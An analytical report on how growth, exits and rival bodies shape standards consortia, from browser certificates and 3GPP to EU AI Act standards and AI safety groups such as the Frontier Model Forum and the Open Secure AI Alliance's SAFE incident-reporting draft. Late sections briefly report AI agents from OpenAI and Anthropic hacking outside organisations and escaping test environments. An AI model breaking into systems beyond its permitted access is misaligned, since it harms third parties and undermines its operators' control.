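The browser makers made concessions too. Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* describes the trend as back on track but slower, and the proposers had postponed the dates between the first and third versions. The issuers could still influence when shorter lifetimes took effect, though they could no longer prevent them.

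The requirement became stricter, but it is less clear how much safer the web became, because the ballots rely mainly on arguments about risk rather than before-and-after measurements. Much of the extra work falls on website owners, who don't vote in the Forum as a class.

### What a large standards budget buys

Dominant companies in mobile phone standards have mostly worked through committees. The Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) began in 1998 and writes the technical specifications that phones and networks follow. By 2000 it had more than 300 member firms. Any of them could propose a new feature with the support of three others, and the supporters then drafted the specification together.

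Bar and Leiponen (2013), in *Committee Composition and Networking in Standard Setting*, found that only 62 of the firms joined any drafting committee between 2000 and 2003. The most active firms joined more than 30 committees in one technical area. In August 2000, Nokia, Motorola, Ericsson and the Japanese operator NTT together held 21 of the about 50 chair and vice-chair posts.

In a 2005 study, Leiponen examined what the influential firms had in common, using data on 122 members that included their size, their patents, and how many other industry groups they belonged to. Each additional group was associated with about 25 percent more chairmanships, with a margin of error from roughly 9 to 43 percent. Firms in more groups also had more success with change requests, which are formal proposals to alter a specification that a committee has largely finished.

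In these groups, companies could settle their differences and gather supporters before the rest of 3GPP saw a proposal. Once Leiponen allowed for membership in them, a firm's size had no clear effect on how many chairmanships it held. But she estimates that fees, travel and staff for one group can cost a company millions of dollars a year, and Motorola belonged to at least 35 groups in 2002.

That study compares firms over a single short period, so it can't show whether the memberships brought influence or influential firms joined more groups. Leiponen (2008), in *Competing Through Cooperation*, gets closer to an answer by following firms over time. She used a merger between industry groups and the arrival of Asian firms, both of which changed companies' connections for reasons largely outside their control. Taking part in outside groups increased a firm's contributions to new specifications,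 and the contacts it made there helped it with change requests. She warns policymakers not to let membership fees shut out small companies.

#### Why newcomers find it hard to catch up

Bar and Leiponen studied how 44 firms decided whether to join each of 64 drafting committees. Firms joined about 12 percent of the time. Each committee member that a firm had never worked with reduced its odds of joining by 77 percent, so one more unfamiliar partner would lower an average chance of joining from 12 percent to about 3 percent.

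Well-connected partners partly offset this. A firm's odds of joining rose by 17 percent for each additional company it would be linked to indirectly, through a partner's earlier committees. For an average firm, one such link raises the chance of joining from 12 percent to about 14 percent, so it takes several to offset one unfamiliar partner.

These results suggest that a new member gets a vote immediately but may wait years for a real part in drafting, because it hasn't worked with anyone yet. The results don't show that the established firms formed a closed group. Firms were more likely to join a committee when their technology differed from the proposer's, which suggests they often joined to learn. The average committee had about six members from two or three industries, and usually one of the members was small.

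The leading companies have changed since then, but drafting still takes enormous resources. Huawei submitted 95,411 contributions between 2016 and June 2024, and 3GPP approved 39 percent of them, according to ABI Research's *Top Three 5G 3GPP Contributors* (2024). Ericsson submitted 78,046 and Nokia 54,892, and 3GPP approved 37 percent of each company's contributions.

These studies don't measure whether the companies that wrote the text made it worse for everybody else. A successful change request may remove a rival's preferred design, or it may correct a mistake. Active firms do work that the others don't, and many quiet members may be content to learn what the standard will contain. The studies are good evidence that money and contacts give companies influence over a standard's content, but much weaker evidence about how companies use that influence.

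### Who writes Europe's AI standards

The same concern has arisen over the European Union's AI Act. The Act sets out legal duties, and JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is writing detailed standards for meeting them. Once the European Commission accepts one of these standards, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. A company could therefore weaken its own legal duties by getting a standard softened.

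Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that the technology industry has far too much influence over this work. The Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 people who took part in JTC 21 and sorted them by employer. Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (2025) reports that 55 percent came from companies or consultancies, 16 percent were academics, and 9 percent, or about 13 people, came from civil society.

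The Observatory put these figures to the European Commission (2025) and asked how it prevented a few large companies from taking over. The Commission replied that inclusiveness was a priority and that several of its officials were following the discussions far more closely than usual. The Observatory later complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry (*How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

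A count of people by employer is useful, but it gives equal weight to someone who drafts every week and someone who rarely attends, and it doesn't show what either asked for. National standards bodies, not individual participants, also have the formal say on the drafts. White and Larsson (2025), in *Standards development for the EU AI Act*, agree that the committee needs more academics and civil society groups, but they describe standards as the result of conflict and compromise between interests with different aims. Companies that build AI systems and companies that buy them, for instance, may want different rules. Only the drafts and comments could show whether industry had weakened a standard.

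Active drafters gained more influence in October 2025, when CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the late standards. According to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), published by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), the two bodies asked JTC 21 to finish key drafts in small groups of experts who were already active. They also let it skip the final vote on any draft that had passed the earlier public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) defends this as a temporary exception and stresses that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. But if a draft passes the enquiry, the comments on it have to wait for the next version of the standard. A group that has the resources to comment but not to draft therefore has less chance of changing the first version.

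By 2026, JTC 21 had 18 published documents and 35 in development, according to a list by Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard, the first important test, on 12 July 2026, and it took effect under the AI Act on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The May draft of the risk management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), had only reached the enquiry stage.

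According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials outside the committee also review each finished standard against the Act and give it legal effect only if it reflects the law accurately. The Commission is therefore rather like a browser maker, since companies write the text but need someone else to accept it.

### Who pays when a standard fails

Browser makers had good reasons to want a strict rule. When an impostor uses an out-of-date certificate, the browser's users are the victims, and they may blame the browser. Complying is also a small burden for browser makers, because issuers and website owners do most of the work. Issuers also have to deal with customers who dislike the change.

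To see how this could apply to AI, suppose a testing rule would cost a leading developer 6 a year and prevent losses of 20, of which only 4 would fall on the developer. The developer would use its influence to block the rule, even though the benefits are more than three times the cost. If the dominant member were instead a bank that relies on the developer's models, it might avoid losses of 3 and pay 1 in higher prices, so it would insist on the rule. And if a new liability law raised the developer's own share of the losses from 4 to 8, the developer would support the rule even if the membership stayed the same.

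So a dominant member tends to raise requirements when it bears the losses from failures, and to lower them when it mainly bears the expense of compliance. The exception is a rule that shuts out rivals, like the strict electrical code that Allied wanted. A member that bears only the losses from failures may demand too much, because others pay to comply. DigiCert's customers would probably have said that the 398-day limit demanded too much.

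For AI developers, the nearest equivalents to browser makers are large customers and the cloud companies that rent out computing power. But several of the largest cloud companies also build AI models, so they would face the costs of compliance too. Customers would also find it harder to enforce a rule, because a bank can't tell how thoroughly a model was tested by using it, the way a browser can read a certificate's expiry date.

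#### What growth does to a dominant member

Growth weakens some kinds of dominance but not others. Suppose a longer-lasting certificate saves a website owner 100 a year, and each percentage point of visitors is worth 20. A browser with 18 percent of the market can impose a shorter limit on certificate lifetimes, because ignoring it would cost the owner 360. If the browser had only 3 percent, the owner would lose just 60 and could ignore the limit. Admitting more issuers changes neither figure. It may even help the browser makers by making each issuer easier to do without. Only new browsers that win over users would reduce an existing browser's power.

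A consortium depends less on one member's money as others pay more. If that member provides 40 of a budget of 100 and ten recruits add 10 each, its share drops to 20 percent. Its influence over drafting falls only if the recruits send people to do the work, and most of 3GPP's members never joined a drafting committee. Growth may not affect reserved board seats. If the founders keep five of nine seats, fifty new members can compete for the other four but cannot outvote the founders.

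Admitting many small developers may therefore do little to weaken an AI consortium's dominant founder. Admitting a few large customers with their own technical staff could do more, particularly if they vote as a separate class.

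## Exits, refusals and rival bodies

Apple could impose its limit on certificate lifetimes because issuers had no other way to reach its users. AI developers have more freedom because they can leave a consortium whose rules they dislike, decline to join it, or help found another. The prospect of any of these can lead a consortium to change its rules in advance.

The usual terms for this subject come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A dissatisfied member can leave (exit) or stay and press for change (voice). The possibility of exit gives voice much of its force, since a group can ignore a member that could never leave. But exit can also weaken voice, because the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave. Hirschman's example was Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. He thought the customers most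 likely to complain had switched to lorries, so the railways were under less pressure to improve.

### How the option to leave affects a rule

Suppose the members of a consortium hold 90 percent of the market and must test each model for 30 days. One member says it will leave unless the others cut the period to 20 days. One way to compare the outcomes is to multiply the number of days by the share of the market covered. If the member has 40 percent of the market and leaves, the 30-day rule covers 50 percent, which gives 15. If the others concede, a 20-day rule covers 90 percent, which gives 18. If the member has only 15 percent of the market, its departure gives 22.5, so by this measure the others should refuse. Conceding is worthwhile only if the member has more than 30 percent of the market.

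Like the earlier testing example, the calculation assumes that outsiders do no testing and that harms add up. It also assumes that the threat is real. The other members can't see a firm's acceptance ceiling, so a firm that would have accepted 30 days may still get the cut by bluffing. If the other members give in, outsiders see a weaker rule and an unchanged list of members.

A strict firm has less leverage when it threatens to leave. If it leaves in protest at a weak rule, the other members keep the rule and lose a critic, though the firm may well go on testing by itself. Its threat is strongest when much of the value of the group's label comes from the firm's name.

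A strict founder's departure can change the result of later votes. Suppose six of nine members want to raise the requirement, which is just enough under a two-thirds rule. If one of the six leaves, the proposal has five votes out of eight and fails. If one of the three opponents leaves instead, it still passes, with six out of eight. Under unanimity, the group loses a member that would have blocked a repeal. New members can therefore weaken a standard without voting against it if their arrival leads a strict founder to leave.

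### Choosing a friendlier body

Forum shopping, or choosing among standards bodies, is a milder option for a company than going without a standard. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) presents a theory in which the owner of a less attractive technology chooses a stricter body and concedes more. Chiao and colleagues later tested this theory.

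For example, suppose users adopt a technology only if they expect it to be worth at least 6 to them, including any concessions. Adoption is worth 6 to the company, minus what it concedes. A technology is equally likely to turn out well or badly, and nobody knows which in advance. A friendly body approves everything, while a strict one approves only the technologies that turn out well.

| Technology | Body | Users' estimate after approval | Concession needed | Company's average gain |
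|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (worth 4 or 10) | Friendly | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Strong (worth 4 or 10) | Strict | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Weak (worth −2 or 4) | Friendly | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Weak (worth −2 or 4) | Strict | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The strong technology's owner chooses the friendly body and concedes nothing. The weak technology's owner does better with the strict body, even though half of its applications fail. Without the strict body, the weak technology's owner would have to concede 5 instead of 2. This fits another of Lerner and Tirole's findings, that owners concede more than they would like when they have few bodies to choose from.

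A friendly body therefore doesn't necessarily produce bad standards. Chiao and colleagues found that friendlier bodies tended to have better standards, as we would expect if good technologies don't need endorsement from a strict body.

If the model holds for AI, a famous developer whose customers already trust it would have the least use for a demanding consortium, while an unknown one might gain a lot from passing its checks. But users in the model can refuse a technology that doesn't reassure them. People harmed by an AI system they never bought can't refuse it, so their interests put no pressure on a developer to choose a strict body.

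### Two departures at the World Wide Web Consortium

In June 2004, the browser makers Opera and Mozilla asked the W3C to extend HTML, the language of web pages, to support applications. The W3C was working on a stricter replacement called XHTML, in which a single syntax error could stop a page from loading. Participants at a workshop in San Jose rejected the request by 14 votes to 8, according to W3C's *2004WebAppsWorkshop/reactions*.

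Two days later, Ian Hickson of Opera and several colleagues founded a rival body, the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG), according to The History of the Web's *When Standards Divide*. In its founding announcement, WHATWG said it would write specifications for the main browsers, "in particular Safari, Mozilla, and Opera."

In 2007 the W3C adopted WHATWG's text as the starting point for its own new version of HTML, and in 2009 it gave up on the next version of XHTML. The two bodies then published competing versions of HTML for several years, until the W3C agreed in 2019 to leave the standard to WHATWG. The browser makers had founded WHATWG after losing the vote at the W3C, and they didn't have to resign from the W3C to do so. They prevailed despite losing the vote because a web standard is useless if browsers don't support it.

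It is hard to say whether the rival body, WHATWG, lowered the standard. It was more forgiving towards people who write web pages, since browsers would still display a page with mistakes. But it demanded more of browser makers by specifying in detail how to handle those mistakes.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, had much less power. It opposed Encrypted Media Extensions, a W3C standard that lets browsers play copy-protected video. Laws in many countries forbid getting around copy protection, even to look for security flaws, so EFF proposed that members promise not to use those laws against legitimate research. On 6 July 2017 the W3C's director decided to publish the standard without such a promise. EFF appealed, arguing that the W3C had never put the idea to its members and that the director therefore shouldn't have overruled their objections.

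The members upheld the decision by 108 votes to 57, with 20 abstentions, according to Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved* (2017). The W3C refused to say how each member had voted. EFF resigned in September 2017 and complained in its letter that the W3C had lent the technology its "staff support, and its moral authority" (quoted in CircleID's *EFF Resigns from World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) over EME Decision*, 2017).

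The W3C published the standard anyway. EFF controlled no browser and no films, so its exit did the others little harm beyond some bad publicity. If all 57 opponents had left, the next proposal of this kind could have passed with no votes against.

### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

Large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and it also admits charities and universities. When the digital rights group Access Now joined, it hoped to help create accountability for harm to human rights. It already thought that ethical principles could only be a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow.

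Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020, after about a year. In its letter, it said that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the partnership, and that it hadn't seen membership change the companies' attitudes. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition and similar surveillance, and had concluded that the partnership was unlikely to support one, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020). It preferred to spend its time on governments, some of which were considering bans.

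This is close to what Hirschman described, since a member that wanted stricter rules left because another route looked more promising. But the departure is weak evidence that growth caused the problem. Civil society's role could have shrunk because new members crowded it out, or because the founders never intended to give it much influence. The partnership published advice and had no binding rule on facial recognition to weaken, so the main effect was that the companies lost a critic within the partnership.

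### Refusing the EU's code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, is a test of what happens when a company refuses a voluntary text backed by law. The code was written by independent experts rather than a consortium. It covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security, though the safety and security chapter is relevant only to developers of the most advanced models. Companies that sign the code can follow it to show that they meet the AI Act. Those that refuse must show this another way, and ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* notes that they might face more scrutiny.

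Meta refused to sign on 18 July, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it thought went beyond the Act. It had already warned in February that it wouldn't sign the draft as it stood, early enough to influence the text. The drafts are public, so a researcher could look for clauses that were later softened. But many companies lobbied over the same drafts, which makes it hard to attribute a change to Meta's threat.

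xAI took a middle course. On 31 July it said it would sign the safety chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported, and it criticised the copyright provisions as excessive. Splitting the code in this way gained a safety signatory without weakening the copyright chapter for anyone else. The danger of allowing partial signatures is that companies may all pick the cheapest chapter, though xAI chose one that can require a great deal of work.

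#### What has happened since

Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign. By April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 signatories to the full code, plus xAI. By August it listed 21, as eight names had disappeared and one had appeared, with no explanation.

The eight were all small companies, such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing. Some of them may not have built general-purpose models, in which case the code required nothing of them. The number of full signatories fell by a quarter, but the code's coverage of leading developers didn't change. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI remain on the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, while Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are absent.

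The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's duties for these models on 2 August 2026, and on 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office expects a provider to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters "another way." If he is right, Meta is still expected to meet the code's standard even though it did not sign.

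The requests covered security against model theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, wouldn't name the recipients. She said some providers hadn't received a request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. She didn't say whether those were the providers that had signed.

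Signing doesn't protect a company from investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that by October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It was unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. xAI's choice of chapters also could not affect its exposure to other laws. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation into X over xAI's Grok under the Digital Services Act in January 2026.

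Meta did give up some influence over how the code is applied, which signatories discuss in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office. They still have plenty of details to discuss. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), for instance, derives a detailed checklist from a single commitment about who in a company is responsible for managing serious risks. Such interpretation can make a requirement stricter or looser in practice without any company signing again.

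Meta doesn't refuse every code. In July 2026 it signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, but warned that too many labels could confuse people (PPC Land, 2026). Google signed the same code with a similar warning.

A company gains less by refusing a code if the law then requires it to prove compliance another way. If following the code costs €10 million and the alternative costs €12 million, refusing costs the company an extra €2 million, which it might pay to keep its freedom. Without the law, refusing would save it €10 million. A purely voluntary consortium should therefore expect more refusals than the EU code has had, and should find threats to leave harder to dismiss.

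### When a rival body raises its standards

Forest certification is the best-known case for the view that competition between bodies does not lower requirements everywhere, even when companies can move to an easier body. Environmental groups, retailers and timber companies founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993 to certify well-managed forests. The American forest industry's trade association soon started its own scheme, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). In 1999 European forest owners created the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), which later endorsed SFI.

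The industry side grew faster. By December 2012, PEFC covered 242 million hectares and FSC 146 million, according to PROFOR (2013).

The sociologist Christine Overdevest argued in *Comparing forest certification schemes* (2010) that the industry schemes nevertheless moved towards FSC's standards. Campaigners published side-by-side comparisons that showed where the industry schemes fell short, and large buyers took notice. Home Depot, the American hardware chain, announced in 1999 that it would favour certified wood. SFI had begun with companies reporting on themselves, but it added outside audits and made its board more independent of the trade association. On this view, a strict rival gives critics something to compare a lax scheme with.

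Whether the standards converged depends on what one measures. A scheme can add a topic to its standard but demand little on it, so two standards may cover the same issues and still differ greatly in strictness. SFI, for example, limits the average size of a clear-cut, an area where loggers remove nearly all the trees, to 120 acres. FSC's standard for the US Pacific coast set the average at 40 acres and the maximum at 60. Overdevest's evidence is stronger for audits and governance than for limits like these.

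Some of the movement may also have been downwards. FSC at first reserved its label for products made entirely from certified wood, but later allowed a "mix" label for products that were only partly certified. It may have been responding to competition or to a shortage of certified wood. Greenpeace, one of FSC's founding members, let its international membership lapse in 2018 because it thought FSC wasn't protecting forests reliably. FSC divides its votes equally among environmental, social and economic members, so Greenpeace's departure didn't reduce the environmental members' share.

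Nobody can observe what would have happened without the industry schemes. Suppose 60 million hectares would have joined a strict scheme with a stringency of 10, for a total of 600 (area times stringency). A rival with a stringency of 4 then draws away 20 million of them and recruits 30 million more that would otherwise have had no certificate. The strict scheme now contributes 400 and the rival 200, so the total remains 600. If comparisons lead the rival to raise its stringency to 6, the total rises to 700. But if the strict scheme then drops to 8 to compete, the total falls to 620.

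AI consortia lack some of the conditions that helped raise standards in forestry. Outsiders can spot a clear-cut more easily than they can tell whether an AI system was tested thoroughly, and few AI customers have pressured suppliers the way Home Depot did. A strict AI consortium might still lead a laxer one to improve if independent researchers compared their requirements and large customers acted on the results.

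### The missing records

Standards bodies rarely publish why a member left. EFF and Access Now explained why they left because public campaigning is their work. A company that leaves because the rules are too strict has good reason to keep quiet. One that leaves because other members are cheating may fear a lawsuit if it says so. The published cases therefore probably exaggerate the share of departing members who wanted stricter rules.

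Firms that never joined are even harder to study. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign the White House accord, and leading labs are absent from the Open Secure AI Alliance, another industry group. A missing name alone doesn't show whether a firm objected to the text, was still deciding or was never invited.

These gaps can make growth look safer than it is. In the ceiling model, about one outsider in four refuses the founders' rule. A researcher who studies only the firms that joined will find that all of them could accept the rule, and may conclude that the next recruits will too. A consortium might also weaken a rule to attract a firm that then decides not to join. The standard would then be lower, with no change in membership to explain it.

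## How AI safety consortia have grown and what they require

AI companies have joined at least five voluntary arrangements on safety since 2016. The Partnership on AI, the Frontier Model Forum and the Open Secure AI Alliance are ongoing organizations. The other two are sets of promises that companies made, one to the White House in 2023 and one at a government summit in Seoul in 2024. Companies that sign a pledge can't rewrite it, so pledges provide little evidence about whether new members weaken written standards. But they can show whether later signers keep their promises as well as the first ones did.

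| | Members at the start | Latest count | Entry conditions | Decision rule | What members must do | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | 5 companies, 2016 | More than 100 | Open to companies, charities and universities | Undisclosed | Nothing binding on how they build AI | No penalty for ignoring advice |
| Frontier Model Forum | 4, July 2023 | 6, September 2026 | Frontier capability, safety record, funding | Undisclosed | Take part, and pay for at least three years | Undisclosed |
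| White House commitments | 7, July 2023 | 16, July 2024 | Agreement with the White House | None (pledge) | Keep eight promises | No penalty |
| Seoul commitments | 16, May 2024 | 20 | Signature | None (pledge) | Publish and follow a safety framework | No penalty |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | More than 35, July 2026 | More than 120, September 2026 | Open to industry, researchers and governments | Undisclosed | Nothing yet, but a draft would require incident reports | Draft avoids enforcement |

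None of the three continuing bodies appears to have published the rule its members use to approve a text, so outsiders can't tell whether a new member could block a requirement or help repeal one.

### The Frontier Model Forum's entry test

The Frontier Model Forum has grown the least. Its four founders announced it on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, which also includes the group's news, shows no other new members up to September 2026.

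Applicants must meet three criteria, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*:

- They must have the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
- They must have a record on safety. This includes publicly acknowledging the risks of frontier models, publishing guidelines for assessing and reducing them, supporting outside research, and having a review process that can delay or suspend a release.
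- They must take part in the Forum's activities and help to fund its safety work for at least three years.

The founding announcement in 2023 listed the same three requirements in much less detail. Companies had to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety, and be willing to contribute. The current version is more demanding on paper because it names the evidence a company must provide. The Forum doesn't say when it added the detail, so Amazon and Meta may have joined under either version.

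It is also unclear how strictly the Forum applies the criteria. Amazon and Meta published their frontier safety frameworks in February 2025, nine months after they joined. The Forum may have accepted less formal documents from them, or added the requirement later. But Microsoft, a founder, also published its framework that month, so the recruits did not lag behind all the founders.

The criteria describe what a company must show to join. The Forum doesn't say whether it checks members again, or what it would do if a member began releasing models against the advice of its own safety reviewers. The three-year funding promise makes an early threat to leave less believable, but it doesn't commit a member to testing.

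Most of the Forum's work is guidance. By September 2026 it had published 23 issue briefs and technical reports, on subjects such as outside assessments and risk thresholds. All but two came out after Amazon and Meta joined, so growth didn't stop the group from agreeing on texts. But eight of the 23 titles include the word "preliminary", "early" or "emerging", and the Forum has published no penalty for members that ignore the guidance.

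The information-sharing agreement of March 2025 comes closer to a requirement. All six members signed it, ten months after the group grew. It covers threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities that are specific to frontier AI. The Forum followed it with a progress update in February 2026 and a brief on incident reporting in May. The agreement is some evidence that a larger group can commit to more than its founders did. How much more is unclear because the Forum hasn't published the terms, which may allow members to share a discovery without requiring them to.

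### The Open Secure AI Alliance recruits first

The Open Secure AI Alliance took nearly the opposite approach, recruiting widely before it had any rules. Nvidia launched it on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes the alliance's purpose as building and sharing open tools.

StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* reported more than 35 founding partners. This fits SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026), which named 13 and mentioned almost two dozen more. A week later, SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported roughly two dozen founders, perhaps because it left out the 13. Either way, the alliance at least tripled in eight days,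 to more than 120 members, adding companies as far from AI development as Visa and BlackRock.

Growth then seems to have slowed. Goodtech's *NVIDIA confie son alliance de sécurité IA à la Linux Foundation* (2026) still counted just over 120 members on 7 September, when the software company Canonical joined.

Joining seems to commit a company to very little. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* invites members to contribute tools, work on shared standards and help shape guidance for policymakers, but it lists no duties. Several members have donated software, including Microsoft, which gave a toolkit for finding risks in AI systems.

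On 2 September, Nvidia handed the Open Secure AI Alliance to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the Foundation promised vendor-neutral governance. This should make the Alliance less dependent on its founder, though a neutral host doesn't by itself determine how members vote.

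#### What SAFE would require

The Alliance's first real requirement would come from the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a system for reporting incidents that it proposed on 4 August. Staff from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), SAFE members would have to report any case in which an AI system:

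- got into someone else's system without permission,
- breached confidential information, or
- kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission.

They would also have to report certain near misses and keep records of what the AI system did, including its prompts and tool use.

Under the draft, a member would tell the affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. The member would also publish a preliminary account within 30 days and an update on its repairs within 90. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of data.

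Parts of the draft are strict. It states, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," and requires a company to report an incident even if its model seemed to be in a simulation. That would cover the events Anthropic disclosed on 31 July, in which three of its models attacked real targets because someone had left a test environment connected to the internet.

Other parts of the draft give members wide discretion. Members would publish the 30-day account only when appropriate, and subject to security, legal and investigative constraints. These qualifiers were already in the first public draft, a week after the launch, when most of the 120 members had only just joined. Such qualifiers often result from bargaining in a large group, but the drafters probably chose these themselves, either because they wanted them or because they expected others to insist on them.

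SAFE would not punish members that do not report. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says the exchange is for shared learning rather than blame or enforcement. SAFE also would not give reporting members a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for what they disclose.

Growth makes near-miss reports more valuable to a consortium without giving a company more reason to make them. Suppose a report does 5 units of harm to the company that makes it, through legal risk and bad publicity, and the lesson is worth 0.1 units to every other member. In a group of 36, the others gain 3.5 units, which is less than the harm to the company. In a group of 121, they gain 12, so the report benefits the group overall. But the company still suffers the same harm and gets none of that benefit. It will report only if it expects the others to do the same, or if something reduces the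 harm.

American pilots have that kind of protection. Nvidia says it modelled SAFE on the aviation reporting system run by the space agency NASA. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, says he once used that system after straying into restricted airspace because NASA had no power to punish him and no commercial interest in the result, and because reporting promptly gave him limited immunity. SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, since governments could take part only as observers. A reader of the article added that air traffic controllers can often see a pilot's mistake without a report, whereas the public learned of the AI incidents only when the companies chose to disclose them.

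#### Who is missing

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not join SAFE at its launch, and The Stack reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were still absent in early September. These absences matter despite the large membership, because SAFE is a response to AI agents escaping from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, and it wouldn't oblige either company to report another escape.

SAFE would still cover some incidents involving their models. For example, a member bank would have to report an incident involving its AI agents even if the agents ran on an OpenAI model. SAFE's coverage would therefore be better for AI products already in use than for unreleased models, which are usually the most capable.

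An Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" on the proposal. That is weak evidence of what members will accept, because the draft doesn't yet bind anyone. In the ceiling model, recruiting 120 members before agreeing on a rule is the worst order. But the draft describes SAFE's members separately from the Alliance's. If companies can belong to the Alliance without joining SAFE, the reluctant ones can stay out of the reporting system instead of demanding a weaker one.

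### The Partnership on AI and its advice

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and Apple joined in January 2017. The partnership has since grown to more than 100 members, many of them charities, universities and media organisations.

The Partnership on AI mostly produces research, guidance and shared resources. In 2020 it launched a public database of AI incidents, and in 2023 it published guidance on releasing AI models safely, which recommends more precautions for more capable models. Members don't have to follow the guidance to keep their membership.

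Its 2023 framework on synthetic media, such as AI-generated video, went a little further. Only ten organisations backed it at first, including OpenAI, TikTok and the BBC, and supporters agreed to write up how they applied it. So a large body can set more demanding standards if it asks for volunteers instead of seeking every member's consent. The framework didn't satisfy members that wanted binding rules, and Access Now had already left partly because it wanted them.

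### Do later signers keep fewer promises?

The White House commitments offer the most direct evidence on AI companies that join late, because companies signed nearly the same text in three rounds. Seven signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. They made eight promises, including to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to protect model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly on what their models can do.

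Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each company and indicator, two researchers separately looked for evidence in what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

Scores averaged 53 percent and ranged from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI. Early signers scored much higher than later ones.

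| | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |

The detailed scores show that the gap was very uneven. The table gives the number of companies in the first two rounds that met some of the indicators most relevant to safety.

| | July signers (of 7) | September signers (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
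| Tested models by internal red-teaming | 6 | 1 |
| Used outside red-teamers | 4 | 4 |
| Reported safety evaluations | 5 | 0 |
| Met at least one indicator on protecting weights | 5 | 1 |
| Reported what their models can do | 7 | 8 |

Every company described its models' capabilities, which customers want to know anyway. The September signers did worst on internal testing and on publishing safety results, both of which cost money and may reveal something embarrassing.

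Adding the September signers lowers the average from 69 to 56 percent, although the July signers do no less than before. It also raises the number of indicators that companies satisfied from 145 to 252. As in the earlier testing example, average compliance falls while coverage rises, but nobody knows how many of the 252 indicators the companies would have satisfied without signing.

#### Timing or type of company

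The gap is large, but the date of signing may explain little of it. Six of the seven July signers are the current members of the Frontier Model Forum. They are leading developers, most of them with enormous resources, and they averaged 74 percent. The seventh, a start-up called Inflection, scored 37 percent, below the September average. If signing early explained the gap, Inflection should have scored higher. Its score is imperfect evidence, though, because Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024.

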